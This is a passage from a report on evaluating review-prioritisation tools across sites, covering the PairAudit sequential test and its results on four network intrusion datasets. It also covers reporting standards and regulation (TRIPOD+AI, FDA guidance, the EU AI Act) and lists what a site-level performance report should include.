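1. The new ranking proposes 333 cases from outside the old queue, and 333 cases in the queue that they could replace.
2. The procedure matches the proposed cases with the ones they would replace, which gives 333 pairs.
3. Reviewers check both cases in 25 randomly chosen pairs. The new ranking wins a pair if only its case is an error, and loses if only the other one is.
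4. A statistical model estimates the probability that the remaining swaps would find more errors than they lose. The office adopts them if this probability is at least 95 percent and at least three pairs had a winner. It rejects them if the probability is below 5 percent.
5. If the result is unclear, reviewers check more pairs. They stop once the test has used about half the budget, and then keep the old queue.

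All the reviews in the test count toward the 1,000. If the office decides after 25 pairs, it has used 50 reviews. It then reviews the 308 remaining cases from the winning side and 642 other cases from the old queue. Because the test checks both cases in each pair, it leaves room for 25 fewer cases from the old queue.

Tao and Jiang tested PairAudit on four sets of network data, each time leaving one type of attack out of the detector's training data. Reviewers could check 10 percent of the cases. The yields in the table are calculated from the published averages.

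| Data set | Reviews | Errors found with the old queue | Errors found with PairAudit | Yield, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 9% and 13% |
| CICIDS2017 | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 40% and 70% |
| X-IIoTID | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 31% and 55% |
| TON-IoT | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 34% and 41% |
| All | 7,803 | 2,146 | 3,459 | 28% and 44% |

PairAudit found more errors on all four data sets, and the test used only 5 to 7 percent of the budget on average. But the yields differ as much across the data sets as they do across the three sites above. If the break-even yield were 25 percent, the pooled yield of 44 percent would pass easily, but the UNSW-NB15 yield of 13 percent would fail.

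A gain on one data set can also hide a loss within it. On X-IIoTID, PairAudit found 461 more errors involving the hidden attack but about 121 fewer among familiar kinds of traffic. Pooling data sets can hide losses too. Trust Score, an older ranking method, found 988 more errors than the old queue across all four data sets, but fewer on two of them.

Tao and Jiang also tried PairAudit on a network of physics researchers, where the new ranking was worse than the old queue. In every run, PairAudit rejected the new ranking after 66 reviews, about 5 percent of the budget. The old queue would have found 1,120 errors, and adopting the new ranking without a test would have found 863, or 257 fewer. With the test, reviewers found 1,097, which is 23 fewer than the old queue would have found.

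All of these decisions were easy. PairAudit adopted the new ranking in all 21,600 runs on the four main data sets, but most of those runs repeated the test on the same data with the pairs in a different order. Results were worse on TON-IoT when the researchers made the contest closer by removing information about neighbours from the new ranking. The test then adopted the new ranking about half the time and used 31 percent of the budget on average. In 20 percent of runs, it adopted the new ranking even though continuing with the old queue would have found more errors.

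The rule would also be risky at a small site. With a budget of 100 reviews, the first decision would come after three pairs. By the method's formula, three wins out of three would be just enough to adopt the new ranking. If every pair had a winner, a ranking no better than the old one would win all three by luck one time in eight.

PairAudit hasn't been tested with real reviewers. Tao and Jiang used the correct answers in the data sets instead, so their simulated reviewers never made mistakes. They also assumed that every review costs the same and every corrected error is equally valuable, and they chose the data sets retrospectively. PairAudit can show whether a new ranking beats the current one on the cases at hand, but a site still has to work out whether the better one is worth its cost.

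### Reporting standards and the law

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a reporting standard for medical prediction models as a checklist of 27 main items. Under the standard, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Where applicable, they should give the sample size and number of outcomes for each data source or setting. They should also say whether and how they measured differences between places such as hospitals, and report any recalibration for particular groups or settings, along with the performance afterward.

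TRIPOD+AI allows a study to report only a pooled figure, because researchers have to report the results of a comparison between hospitals only if they made one. Its checklist for abstracts includes performance with a confidence interval but nothing about subgroups or sites. TRIPOD+AI is also only a guide to reporting, so a study can follow every item and still show that a model works badly.

The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains only nonbinding recommendations. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), manufacturers should test a device on data from sites that didn't supply the training data and plan their subgroup analysis in advance. They also shouldn't clean the test data, because real files are often messy. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers should explain how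 they ensured that results generalise across patient populations and clinical sites. A manufacturer could apparently do all this without publishing a result for each hospital.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version of this guidance on a lower-priority list. It has since become a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), but the guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026. Guidance on planned changes to AI devices is already final. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation. A manufacturer that expects to recalibrate its device for different hospitals might be able to include the recalibration in such a plan.

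The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, most of which didn't yet apply in October 2026. Under Article 10, the data used to build and test a system must take account of the particular setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Neither article requires a separate result for each site.

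The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits. An error flagger for benefit decisions might fall outside it, because Article 6 exempts some systems that only improve the result of work a person has already completed, or that detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, and many benefit tools may do so.

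### What a report should contain

A buyer could check most of the problems described here if developers published the following:

- the number of cases, reviews and confirmed errors at each site, including sites that dropped out
- each site's base error rate, estimated from a random sample of its cases
- the review rule, the threshold at each site, and the date and data used to set it
- yield and capture for each site and important subgroup, with intervals and the number of errors behind them
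- the range of yields to expect at a new site
- who confirmed the errors, how often reviewers disagreed, and how many errors they corrected
- the cost of a review, the assumed value of finding an error, and the sites that fall below the break-even yield
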